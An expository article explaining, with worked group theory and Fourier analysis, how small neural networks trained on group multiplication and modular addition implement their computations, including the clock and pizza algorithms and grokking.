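# Representation-theoretic explanations of neural networks trained on group operations

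## Groups, representations and the networks trained on them

A small neural network can learn the multiplication table of a finite group by learning to predict the product of two given elements. Researchers have found regular patterns in the trained weights of such networks, and they describe these patterns with representation theory, which studies groups by writing their elements as matrices. For addition modulo a number, the patterns are sine waves. For more complicated groups, they look like entries of larger matrices, or like step functions with one value on each block of elements, and researchers have disagreed about which description is right. The mathematics is standard, and groups of four or six elements illustrate nearly all of it.

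### Groups and cosets

A group is a set $G$ with an operation that combines any two elements of $G$ into an element of $G$ and obeys three rules. The operation is associative, so $(ab)c = a(bc)$. There is an identity element $e$ with $ae = ea = a$. Every element $a$ has an inverse $a^{-1}$ with $aa^{-1} = a^{-1}a = e$. The integers under addition form a group with identity 0, but the natural numbers do not, since 3 has no inverse among them. The order of a group $G$, written $|G|$, is the number of elements in it.

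Two families of groups matter here. The cyclic group $C_n$ consists of the numbers 0 to $n-1$ under addition modulo $n$. For example, $C_{12}$ works like the hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The symmetric group $S_n$ consists of all permutations of $n$ objects, and the product $\sigma\tau$ means "apply $\tau$, then $\sigma$". $S_3$ has six elements: the identity, the three swaps (12), (13) and (23), and the two 3-cycles (123) and (132). The cycle (123) sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and (132) reverses it. A group is abelian if the order of the two inputs makes no difference. $C_n$ is abelian, but $S_3$ is not, because (12)(23) = (123) while (23)(12) = (132).

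A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group under the same operation. The permutations in $S_3$ that leave 3 in place form the subgroup $H = \{e, (12)\}$. Multiplying every element of $H$ on the left by a fixed $g$ gives the left coset $gH$, and multiplying on the right gives the right coset $Hg$. The left cosets of $H$ are

- $H = \{e, (12)\}$, the permutations that send 3 to 3,
- $(13)H = \{(13), (123)\}$, those that send 3 to 1,
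- $(23)H = \{(23), (132)\}$, those that send 3 to 2.

So the left cosets group permutations by where they send 3, and the right cosets group them by which number they send to 3. For example, $H(13) = \{(13), (132)\}$ contains the two permutations that send 1 to 3. The left cosets of any subgroup partition the group into sets of equal size, and so do the right cosets.

Conjugating $H$ by $g$ gives $gHg^{-1}$, which is also a subgroup. With $g = (13)$ the result is $K = \{e, (23)\}$, the permutations that leave 1 in place. Conjugate subgroups differ only by a relabelling of the objects, and they share cosets. For example, the left coset $(13)H$ is also the right coset $K(13)$.

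A subgroup is normal if conjugation never changes it, or equivalently if its left and right cosets coincide. In an abelian group every subgroup is normal. In $S_3$ the subgroup $\{e, (123), (132)\}$ is normal. Its elements are the even permutations, those made from an even number of swaps, and in $S_n$ the even permutations form the alternating group $A_n$. For a normal subgroup, the cosets of two elements determine the coset of their product. For example, an even permutation times an odd one is always odd. $H$ lacks this property. Both (13) and (123) lie in $(13)H$, yet (13)(13) = $e$ lies in $H$ while (123)(123) = (132) lies in $(23)H$. The difference matters for any network that might multiply by tracking cosets. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that for $n$ above 4 the alternating group is the only normal subgroup of $S_n$, apart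 from the whole group and the identity alone, so parity is the only part of the answer that can be found by multiplying cosets in this way.

### Representations and characters

A representation $\rho$ of a group assigns to each element $g$ an invertible matrix $\rho(g)$ so that products match: $\rho(gh) = \rho(g)\rho(h)$. (The word has a different sense in machine learning, where it means a network's internal encoding of its inputs.) The cyclic group has an obvious one. Send the number $x$ to the rotation of the plane by the angle $2\pi x/n$,

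$$\rho(x) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos(2\pi x/n) & -\sin(2\pi x/n) \\ \sin(2\pi x/n) & \cos(2\pi x/n) \end{pmatrix}.$$

Rotating by $2\pi x/n$ and then by $2\pi y/n$ is the same as rotating by $2\pi(x+y)/n$. Reducing $x+y$ modulo $n$ doesn't change the rotation, because it only removes full turns. Multiplying the angle by an integer $k$, to get $2\pi kx/n$, gives another representation, and $k$ is called its frequency.

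$S_3$ has a representation by 3×3 permutation matrices, which shuffle the coordinates of a vector. This representation splits into two smaller ones. The first is on the line through (1,1,1), where every permutation leaves every vector fixed. The second is on the plane of vectors whose coordinates sum to zero, where the six permutations act as the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle. The plane does not split further, because a rotation by 120 degrees preserves no line in it. A representation that does not split is called irreducible, or an irrep, and every representation of a finite group is a sum of irreps.

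$S_3$ has exactly three irreducible representations (irreps). The trivial irrep sends every element to 1. The sign irrep sends even permutations to 1 and odd ones to −1. The standard irrep is the two-dimensional action of $S_3$ on the plane as the symmetries of an equilateral triangle. The standard irrep of $S_n$ has dimension $n-1$.

The character of a representation is the trace of its matrices, $\chi_\rho(g) = \mathrm{tr}\,\rho(g)$, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. It is largest at the identity. Every element $g$ of a finite group satisfies $g^m = e$ for some positive integer $m$, so $\rho(g)^m = I$. Each eigenvalue of $\rho(g)$ is therefore a complex number whose $m$-th power is 1, so it lies on the unit circle. The trace is the sum of the $d$ eigenvalues, where $d$ is the dimension of the representation. Its real part is at most $d$, and it equals $d$ only when every eigenvalue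 is 1, which forces $\rho(g) = I$ because $\rho(g)^m = I$. For the rotations above, the character is $2\cos(2\pi x/n)$, which peaks at 2 when $x = 0$.

If $\rho$ is faithful, meaning that different elements get different matrices, then the character reaches its maximum only at the identity. Since $z = xy$ exactly when $xyz^{-1}$ is the identity, the character of $xyz^{-1}$ is at its maximum exactly when $z$ is the correct product. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) base their account of the trained networks on this fact in *A Toy Model of Universality*.

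In the permutation representation of $S_3$, the character of an element is the trace of its permutation matrix, which counts the objects that stay in place: 3 for the identity, 1 for a swap and 0 for a 3-cycle. This representation is the sum of the trivial irrep and the standard one, so subtracting the trivial character, which is always 1, gives the standard character, whose values are 2, 0 and −1. All three swaps share one value, and both 3-cycles share another, because elements of the same type are conjugate and conjugation never changes a trace.

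| Irrep of $S_3$ | Dimension | Identity | Swaps | 3-cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Standard | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum, each row times its dimension | | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is six times the indicator function of the identity. The sign character alone cannot separate the identity from a 3-cycle, since it is 1 on both. The standard character alone does distinguish the identity from the other elements. Doubled, it is 4 on the identity, 0 on swaps and −2 on 3-cycles, so the smallest gap between the identity and any other element is 4. Adding the sign character gives 5, −1 and −1, which widens that gap to 6. The trivial character adds the same constant everywhere and changes no gap.

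### Fourier transforms on a group

The same sum appears, in more familiar clothes, in the discrete Fourier transform. That transform takes a function $f$ on the numbers 0 to $n-1$ and writes it as a sum of waves:

$$\hat f(k) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} f(t)\,e^{-2\pi i kt/n}, \qquad f(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \hat f(k)\,e^{2\pi i kt/n}.$$

If $n = 4$ and $f$ is 1 at zero and 0 elsewhere, every coefficient $\hat f(k)$ is 1, and the second formula becomes $f(t) = \frac14\left[1 + (-1)^t + 2\cos(\pi t/2)\right]$. The bracket is 4 at $t = 0$ and 0 at the other three points. These values correspond to 6, 0, 0 for $S_3$.

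The resemblance arises because the value of the wave $e^{2\pi i kt/n}$ at $s+t$ is its value at $s$ times its value at $t$, which is the defining property of a representation, here with 1×1 matrices. The $n$ waves are the complex irreps of $C_n$. A network's weights are real numbers, however, and for a real function the terms at $k$ and $-k$ combine into one real wave $A\cos(2\pi kt/n + \varphi)$ with phase $\varphi$. Over the real numbers, $k$ and $-k$ therefore count as one frequency and together form the two-dimensional rotation representation given earlier. $C_{113}$, a standard test case for modular addition, has 56 such frequencies besides the constant.

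For any finite group the irreps take over the role of the waves. The Fourier coefficient of a function $f$ at an irrep $\rho$ is a $d_\rho \times d_\rho$ matrix, where $d_\rho$ is the dimension of $\rho$, and an inversion formula rebuilds the function:

$$\hat f(\rho) = \sum_{g \in G} f(g)\rho(g), \qquad f(g) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{\rho} d_\rho\,\mathrm{tr}\big[\hat f(\rho)\rho(g^{-1})\big].$$

Put in the indicator of the identity. Each $\hat f(\rho)$ is the identity matrix, and the inversion formula becomes the sum of characters weighted by dimension, divided by $|G|$. For $S_3$ this is the bottom row of the table, divided by 6. At $g = e$ every character equals its dimension, so the formula reduces to

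$$\sum_\rho d_\rho^2 = |G|.$$

The squared dimensions of the irreps of $S_3$ sum to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The seven irreps of $S_5$ have dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, whose squares sum to 120.

The count also shows that every function on the group is a weighted sum of the irreps' matrix entries in exactly one way. An irrep of dimension $d$ has $d^2$ entries, each of which is a function on the group. Together the irreps supply $|G|$ such functions, all orthogonal to one another if the matrices are chosen to preserve length. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses these functions as coordinates for a network's weights. In general, the count requires complex irreps. Over the reals, $C_3$ has the trivial irrep and one two-dimensional rotation irrep, so the squared dimensions sum to 5 instead of 3. The sum is too large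 because the four entries of a rotation matrix contain only two independent functions, a cosine and a sine. The symmetric groups avoid this problem because all their complex irreps can be written with real matrices.

### The task and late generalisation

In the group composition task, a network receives an ordered pair $(x, y)$ of elements of a finite group $G$ and must predict the product $xy$ from among all $|G|$ elements. Each input is a one-hot vector of length $|G|$, with a 1 in the position assigned to that element and 0s elsewhere. In $C_{113}$, for example, the vector for 7 is as far from the vector for 8 as from the vector for 50. The encoding carries no information about the group's structure, so any such structure in the trained weights must come from the pattern of correct answers.

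Chughtai and colleagues train on a random 40% of the multiplication table and test on the rest. For $S_5$ the table has 14,400 entries, so the network trains on 5,760 products and is tested on the other 8,640. Training lasts 250,000 steps, each using all the training pairs, and weight decay pulls every weight towards zero. Stander and colleagues repeat this set-up with 128 networks for $S_5$ and 100 for $S_6$.

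Networks trained in this way usually memorise first and generalise much later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported this behaviour and gave it that name. They found that accuracy on unseen pairs can rise from chance to perfect long after the network has overfitted the training pairs, and that smaller training sets need more optimisation before this happens. Chughtai and colleagues saw the same delay consistently across 50 random seeds on $S_5$.

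Chughtai and colleagues studied the delay in one of their $S_5$ networks by separating the hidden activations into the part that their proposed algorithm predicts and everything else. They tracked the loss on all pairs with only the predicted part kept, and the loss on the training pairs with only that part removed. In roughly the first 2,000 steps, the network memorises, and removing the predicted part does not increase the loss. From then until about step 87,000, removing it increases the loss more and more, although the ordinary training and test losses barely change. The test loss collapses only between steps 87,000 and 120,000, as weight decay removes what remains of the memorised solution. This suggests that the general solution is in place well before test accuracy shows it, provided that their algorithm correctly describes the general part, which Stander and colleagues dispute. Regardless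 of that dispute, the sum of squared weights peaks at the end of memorisation and then declines, so the general solution needs smaller weights than the memorised one.

The delay also occurs on tasks that don't involve groups. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks. They attribute it to a mismatch in how training and test loss vary with the overall size of the weights. Training loss follows an L-shaped curve and test loss a U-shaped one, so a network with large weights can fit its training data perfectly while its test loss is still high. Regular weights can also form without the delay. He and colleagues train on the complete table, which leaves nothing unseen to generalise to, and each neuron still settles on a single irrep. Grokking drew attention to these networks, but explaining the delay is a separate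 problem from explaining the weights.

### The network as a set of functions on the group

Most of the work on general groups uses a network with one hidden layer. It has separate input tables for the left and the right element, because order matters in a non-abelian group. Since nothing non-linear happens before the hidden layer, each table and the matrix after it collapse into a single table, and the whole network reduces to

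$$f(z \mid x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[l_i(x) + r_i(y)\big].$$

Here $f(z \mid x,y)$ is the logit of $z$, the network's score for $z$ as the answer, and the network outputs the candidate with the highest score. Neuron $i$ looks up one number for $x$ and one for $y$, adds them, replaces a negative sum with zero (the ReLU), and multiplies the result by an output weight for each candidate $z$. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses this form with an extra bias $b(z)$ for each answer. The theory is easier when the neuron squares the sum instead of applying a ReLU, as in the network that He and colleagues study.

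Two neurons are enough for the smallest case, the group $\{1, -1\}$ under multiplication. The first computes $\mathrm{ReLU}[x - y]$ and the second $\mathrm{ReLU}[y - x]$. Both have output weight $-z$, and the bias is $z$, so the logit for answer $z$ is $z(1 - |x - y|)$. This equals $z$ when the inputs agree, which makes 1 the network's answer, and $-z$ when they differ, which makes the answer −1. Wu and colleagues find this arrangement in networks trained on permutations, with the sign of each permutation in place of the number. Even this case needs the ReLU. Without it, the logit for 1 minus the logit for −1 would be a function of $x$ plus a function of $y$. Such a sum can't be positive at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but negative at both (1, −1) and (−1, 1), because its values at the first two points have the same total as its values at the other two.

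Each of $l_i$, $r_i$ and $u_i$ assigns one number to each group element, so each is a function on the group. A network for $S_5$ with 128 hidden neurons has 384 such functions, each on 120 elements, and the Fourier transform described earlier applies to all of them. As a baseline for detecting structure, an irrep of dimension $d$ accounts for about $d^2/|G|$ of the total variance in random weights, or 13% for the standard irrep of $S_5$. In trained networks, a few irreps account for nearly all of the variance.

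The same weights can also show another kind of structure. One example is the function on $S_3$ that equals 1 on permutations that send 3 to 1, −1 on those that send 3 to 2, and 0 on those that leave 3 in place. It is constant on the left cosets of $H$, and we call such a function coset-concentrated. Because its values average to zero, it is also a combination of matrix entries of the standard irrep alone, and we call such a function irrep-sparse. Sorting these weights by coset shows three flat steps, while taking their Fourier transform shows one irrep. Both descriptions are correct, but neither yet explains how the network multiplies.

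A description of the circuit specifies which numbers each neuron looks up, what the ReLU does to their sum, and how the outputs add up to favour the right answer. For modular addition, this description needs only sines and cosines, and it can predict the logits well without any group theory. Calling a frequency an irreducible representation of $C_{113}$ might then be no more than a translation. Group theory would add to the description only if it explained something the list of neurons leaves open, such as why networks that learn different sets of frequencies perform equally well. The relevant mathematics there concerns automorphisms, which are relabellings of a group that leave its multiplication table intact.

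## Fourier features in networks that add modulo a number

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues gave the first detailed description of such a circuit. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo $p = 113$. Its input is a sequence of three tokens, $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and an embedding table turns each into a vector. An attention layer then brings information about $a$ and $b$ to the position of the equals sign, in proportions that depend on $a$ and $b$. A hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons processes the result, and an output matrix turns their activations into 113 logits. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs and reached nearly perfect accuracy on the rest after about 10,000 passes through the training set.

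### The algorithm and the evidence for it

Write $\omega = 2\pi k/p$ for the angle that belongs to frequency $k$. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network works in four steps.

1. The embedding turns $a$ into $\cos\omega a$ and $\sin\omega a$, and $b$ into $\cos\omega b$ and $\sin\omega b$, at a few key frequencies.
2. The attention and hidden layers multiply these numbers to get $\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\sin\omega b$ and $\sin\omega(a+b) = \sin\omega a\cos\omega b + \cos\omega a\sin\omega b$.
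3. The output weights for a candidate $c$ are multiples of $\cos\omega c$ and $\sin\omega c$. Multiplying and adding gives $\cos\omega(a+b)\cos\omega c + \sin\omega(a+b)\sin\omega c = \cos\omega(a+b-c)$.
4. The logit adds up these cosines over the key frequencies, with a positive coefficient $\alpha_k$ for each:

$$f(c \mid a,b) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

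Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer, and the cosines partly cancel for other values of $c$. Each cosine is half the character of the rotation irrep with frequency $k$, evaluated at $a+b-c$. Steps 1, 3 and 4 need only lookup tables and sums. Step 2 is harder because it requires multiplying a function of $a$ by a function of $b$.

The trained weights fit this description closely. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies have appreciable size in the embedding, and five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) matter in later layers. If the algorithm is right, the matrix from hidden neurons to logits needs only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these five key frequencies. Those ten directions reproduce the matrix with an error below 0.55% of its norm. Along each direction, the hidden activations are close to a multiple of $\cos\omega(a+b)$ or $\sin\omega(a+b)$, which explains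 93% to 98% of their variance. The formula above, with five fitted coefficients, explains 95% of the variance in the roughly 1.4 million logits for all inputs.

A good fit doesn't show that the network depends on these components, so Nanda and colleagues also deleted or replaced parts of the computation and measured the loss.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
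| Replace the logits with the fitted sum of five cosines | $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Delete all Fourier components of the logits except those at the key frequencies | $7.2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden activations | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Remove only the ten directions from the hidden activations | 5.27 |

Guessing uniformly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than chance without the ten directions. Everything outside the key frequencies seems to be noise, since deleting it lowers the loss. The same holds for four other random seeds, which use only three or four key frequencies each. One seed uses frequencies 40, 44 and 53, and another uses 2, 9, 19 and 31. Removing a seed's key frequencies raises its loss to between 6.5 and 11.

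The fit is weaker for individual neurons. A quadratic polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing those 433 neurons with their polynomials raises the loss by only 3%.

Nanda and colleagues ran the same kind of deletion at intermediate stages of training, and Chughtai and colleagues later adapted the method to permutations. In modular addition, the Fourier circuit forms between passes 1,400 and 9,400, and the test loss falls only after that, the same order as for permutations.

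### Why the network uses several frequencies

Let $t = a+b-c$ be the error of a candidate answer $c$. For any non-zero frequency $k$, $\cos(2\pi kt/113)$ reaches its maximum only at the correct answer, because 113 is prime. One frequency would therefore be enough for perfect accuracy in exact arithmetic, but the margin would be small. Multiplying by $k$ only permutes the non-zero values of $t$ modulo 113, so at every frequency the best wrong answer scores $\cos(2\pi/113) \approx 0.9985$, about 0.0015 below the peak of 1.

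A smaller modulus makes the effect of additional frequencies easy to see. For $p = 7$ there are only three frequencies, and their sums with equal weights are as follows.

| Frequencies | $t = 0$ | $t = \pm1$ | $t = \pm2$ | $t = \pm3$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.38 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | 1.60 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.50 |

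The margin grows faster than the number of frequencies, rising from 0.38 to 0.80 to 1.17 per frequency. The last row is the indicator function of zero, up to an additive constant and a scale factor; this follows from the Fourier inversion formula. For any odd $p$, the full set of $(p-1)/2$ frequencies gives $(p-1)/2$ at the right answer and $-\tfrac12$ everywhere else, so the margin is $p/2$.

Nanda and colleagues explain how this works for their own network. At frequency 14 the error $t = 8$ is almost invisible, because $14 \times 8 = 112$ is one short of a full turn and the cosine is 0.998. At frequency 35 the same error gives −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out. The error $t = 16$ survives both, with 0.994 and 0.961, but frequency 52 gives about −0.65 there. (The paper prints −0.56, but $52 \times 16$ leaves remainder 41, whose cosine is −0.65.) Weighting the frequencies equally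 and checking all 112 errors gives these margins:

| Frequencies, $p = 113$ | Peak | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35 | 2 | 0.045 |
| 14, 35, 52 | 3 | 0.53 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 5 | 2.41 |
| All 56 | 56 | 56.5 |

The loss is the average of $-\ln$ of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. A cosine at a single frequency would need an amplitude of about 10,000 to reach the observed loss of $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, while cosines at the five key frequencies need amplitudes of only about 7 each. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so using a handful of frequencies incurs a much smaller penalty than using one.

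This calculation doesn't determine how many frequencies a network will use. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier results and reports that one-layer transformers use three to eight frequencies, while networks with one hidden layer and no attention use about $n/2$, which is nearly all of them. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found all 11 frequencies in a network of 512 ReLU neurons trained modulo 23.

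### How a layer of neurons multiplies

The attention layer can do part of the multiplication. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, each attention head mixes $a$ and $b$ in a nearly sinusoidal proportion, about one half plus a multiple of the difference between a wave in $a$ and the same wave in $b$. In two of the four heads, this proportion multiplies an embedding with the same frequency, giving products of sines and cosines. The other two heads mostly amplify the embedding. This leaves open what the hidden layer does. In a network without attention, the hidden layer has to do all the multiplying.

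If the neurons square their input, the algebra is short. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down explicit weights for such a network. A neuron with frequency $k$ looks up $\cos(\omega a + \varphi)$ for the first input and $\cos(\omega b + \psi)$ for the second, adds them and squares the sum:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\big[\cos(\omega a+\varphi)+\cos(\omega b+\psi)\big]^2 = {} & 1 + \tfrac12\cos(2\omega a+2\varphi) + \tfrac12\cos(2\omega b+2\psi) \\
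& + \cos\!\big(\omega(a+b)+\varphi+\psi\big) + \cos\!\big(\omega(a-b)+\varphi-\psi\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The useful term is the one in $a+b$, and the other four get in the way. Gromov gives the neuron the output weight $\cos(\omega c + \varphi + \psi)$, so the output phase is the sum of the two input phases. The product with the $a+b$ term is

$$\tfrac12\cos\omega(a+b-c) + \tfrac12\cos\!\big(\omega(a+b+c)+2\varphi+2\psi\big),$$

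and the product with the $a-b$ term is

$$\tfrac12\cos\!\big(\omega(a-b-c)-2\psi\big) + \tfrac12\cos\!\big(\omega(a-b+c)+2\varphi\big).$$

Only the term $\tfrac12\cos\omega(a+b-c)$ is free of phases. The other three terms of the square also contain some combination of $\varphi$ and $\psi$ after the multiplication. If $N$ neurons have the same frequency and independent random phases, the phase-free terms add up to $\tfrac{N}{2}\cos\omega(a+b-c)$, while the sum of the other terms grows only like $\sqrt N$. A single neuron therefore approximates the product poorly, but summing over enough neurons makes the approximation as accurate as desired.

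Gromov compared these weights with trained ones and found that in trained networks the sum of the two input phases minus the output phase clusters around zero, as the construction requires. Trained networks also reach high accuracy with fewer neurons than networks with random phases, because training arranges the phases so that the unwanted terms cancel better. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, consider this evidence insufficient, since a network with roughly single-frequency weights could still compute its answer in another way.

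The construction also works for other activation functions, and the reason takes only a few lines. Let the neurons apply any function $\sigma$ to the sum of the two cosines, and average over independent uniform phases. Put $x = \omega a + \varphi$ and $y = \omega b + \psi$. These are again independent and uniform, and the output weight becomes $\cos\!\big(x + y - \omega(a+b-c)\big)$. Expanding that cosine gives an average of

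$$C\cos\omega(a+b-c), \qquad C = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\cos x+\cos y)\cos(x+y)\big],$$

because the sine part changes sign when $x$ and $y$ do, and averages to zero. For squaring, $C = \tfrac12$. For ReLU, $C = 4/(3\pi^2) \approx 0.135$. This is positive, so random phases are sufficient for a ReLU layer as well, given enough neurons. Gromov reports that ReLU needs a wider layer than squaring to reach full accuracy.

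The argument doesn't require the input weights to be cosines, since any wave with the same period would do. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) tested this by building networks with independent random phases, using 40 seeds and a range of widths. Square waves in the input weights gave higher accuracy than cosines under ReLU, but lower accuracy under squaring. When both waves have the same mean square, the constant $C$ is also higher for square waves under ReLU (0.203, compared with 0.191 for cosines) and lower under squaring (0.81, compared with 1). So the sinusoid may be partly a product of the activation function, even though the period comes from the task.

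### ReLU neurons as numerical integration

The cancellation changes if $a$ and $b$ go through the same table. In a transformer with constant attention, the attention layer merely adds the two embeddings, so each neuron sees both inputs with a single phase $\varphi$. Its input is then

$$\cos(\omega a+\varphi)+\cos(\omega b+\varphi) = 2\cos\!\Big(\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\Big)\cos\!\Big(\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\Big).$$

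The factor with $a-b$ contains no phase, so averaging over phases cannot remove it. If the activation is squaring and the output weight is $\cos(\omega c+2\varphi)$, the average over phases is $\cos^2\!\big(\omega(a-b)/2\big)\cos\omega(a+b-c)$. The second cosine in the neuron's input has half the required angle, so the hidden layer has to double it.

Yip and colleagues worked out how ReLU neurons do this in transformers with constant attention, trained modulo 59. They found that most neurons have one dominant frequency, the same at input and output, and that the output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase. For one frequency they plotted the two phases against each other, and a straight line fitted with $R^2$ above 0.99. The doubling led them to the integral

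$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big[\cos\!\Big(\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\Big)\Big]\cos(\omega c+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac23\cos\omega(a+b-c).$$

A hidden layer has finitely many neurons, so it approximates this integral by a sum of rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle: its phase is the point where the rectangle stands, its activation times its output weight gives the height, and the overall size of its weights gives the width. A negative sign on the $a-b$ factor makes no difference, because the integral has the same value when the sign inside the ReLU flips. The frequency's contribution to the logit is therefore proportional to

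$$\Big|\cos\!\Big(\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big|\cos\omega(a+b-c).$$

Yip and colleagues checked this account using the weights alone, without running the network on every pair of inputs. The error of a rectangle sum depends on how far apart the phases are and how steep the function is. Here the slope is at most 2, which let them bound the hidden layer's error. Their bounds are non-vacuous, meaning the error is provably smaller than the quantity the layer computes. Earlier work had established the doubling only by trying all the inputs. Yip and colleagues also report the same structure in another 150 transformers.

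Evenly spaced phases make the sum much more efficient than random ones. With squaring and a single table, three neurons at phases of 0, 120 and 240 degrees cancel all the unwanted terms exactly. Training moves in this direction. He and colleagues found that within each frequency group of their network modulo 23, the averages of $\cos$ and $\sin$ of $\varphi$, $2\varphi$, $3\varphi$ and $4\varphi$ are all close to zero. They prove that phases balanced in this way, together with a full set of frequencies, make the network approximate what they call a "flawed indicator function" of the right answer. The formula for squaring shows where a flaw can come from. Since

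$$\cos^2\!\Big(\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\Big)\cos\omega(a+b-c) = \tfrac12\cos\omega(a+b-c)+\tfrac14\cos\omega(2a-c)+\tfrac14\cos\omega(2b-c),$$

summing over all frequencies gives a peak at $c = a+b$ and two false peaks, half as high, at $c = 2a$ and $c = 2b$. The network still answers correctly, but its margin is smaller.

### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) had already found the factor in $a-b$ and argued that it indicates a different algorithm. They compared two one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention. Both arrange the numbers in circles in their embeddings, as Nanda and colleagues had seen. They named the algorithm with logits $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$ the clock, because it adds angles as a clock adds hours, and the one with logits $|\cos(\omega(a-b)/2)|\cos\omega(a+b-c)$ the pizza.

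The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. Both pairs sum to 4 modulo 12. The pair 7 and 9 has the same sum, but its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network only needs to identify which line a midpoint is near. The regions closest to each line look like pairs of pizza slices. Adding the embeddings gives the midpoint up to scale, and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values, which are the same for opposite points on a line. For example, $|\cos\theta|-|\sin\theta|$ is close to $\cos 2\theta$.

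The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Modulo 12, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor $|\cos(\omega(a-b)/2)|$ drops to 0.027 for the pairs that are closest to opposite.

Two measurements distinguish the pizza and clock algorithms. *Gradient symmetricity* is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of $a$ and $b$. A pizza depends on the embeddings only through their sum, so the two gradients are equal. A clock multiplies the embeddings, so the gradient for each input depends on the other input, and the two gradients generally differ. *Distance irrelevance* is the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, averaged over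 all differences and divided by that logit's standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that $a-b$ determines the logit almost completely. Zhong and colleagues treat values up to 0.4 as typical of pizzas and higher values as typical of clocks.

| Measurement | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
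| Accuracy with only the first three circles of the embedding | 100% | 91.4% |

Zhong and colleagues also reduced the embedding of the constant-attention network to one circle at a time. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. With a single circle, accuracy fell to zero at particular values of $a-b$, as the pizza formula predicts. Numbers opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on another, so using several frequencies also lets the network handle the differences at which a single circle fails.

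The constant-attention network also has "accompanying" circles at twice each main frequency. Their midpoints contribute $-\cos\omega(a-b)\cos\omega(a+b-c)$ to the logits, which is largest at the right answer where the main circle fails. Adding 0.42 times this term to the pizza's logits makes them look more like a clock's, because the factor $|\cos(\omega(a-b)/2)|$, which ranges from 0 to 1, is replaced by one that stays between 0.42 and about 0.72. In the trained network that Zhong and colleagues examined, the accompanying circles mattered little by the end of training, and alone they reached only 16.7% accuracy. Yip and colleagues, however, say such doubled frequencies explain the puzzling fact that some supposed pizzas have logits closer to the clock formula.

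Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention continuously between constant and ordinary. One-layer transformers switched from pizza to clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks in between may run a clock on some circles and a pizza on others. Ordinary attention doesn't guarantee a clock, since after several tries they trained a wide network with ordinary attention that was a pizza by both measures, with distance irrelevance 0.156 and gradient symmetricity 0.995.

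These measurements describe the logits and gradients but do not identify which part of the network multiplies. The averaging argument above shows that a layer with separate input tables and independent phases produces clock logits without attention. In line with this, Zhong and colleagues found very high distance irrelevance in a network that concatenates the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ before a single hidden layer. But training also affects which of the possible circuits a network learns. When they gave $a$ and $b$ different embeddings and added them, the network behaved much like one with a shared embedding, although it can represent the same functions as the concatenating network.

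Networks also learn solutions other than clocks and pizzas. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy had embeddings that met the paper's strict test for circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Others had embeddings shaped like lines or three-dimensional curves, which the paper doesn't explain. The detailed Fourier account therefore covers a large and well-studied class of solutions, but not every network that adds correctly.

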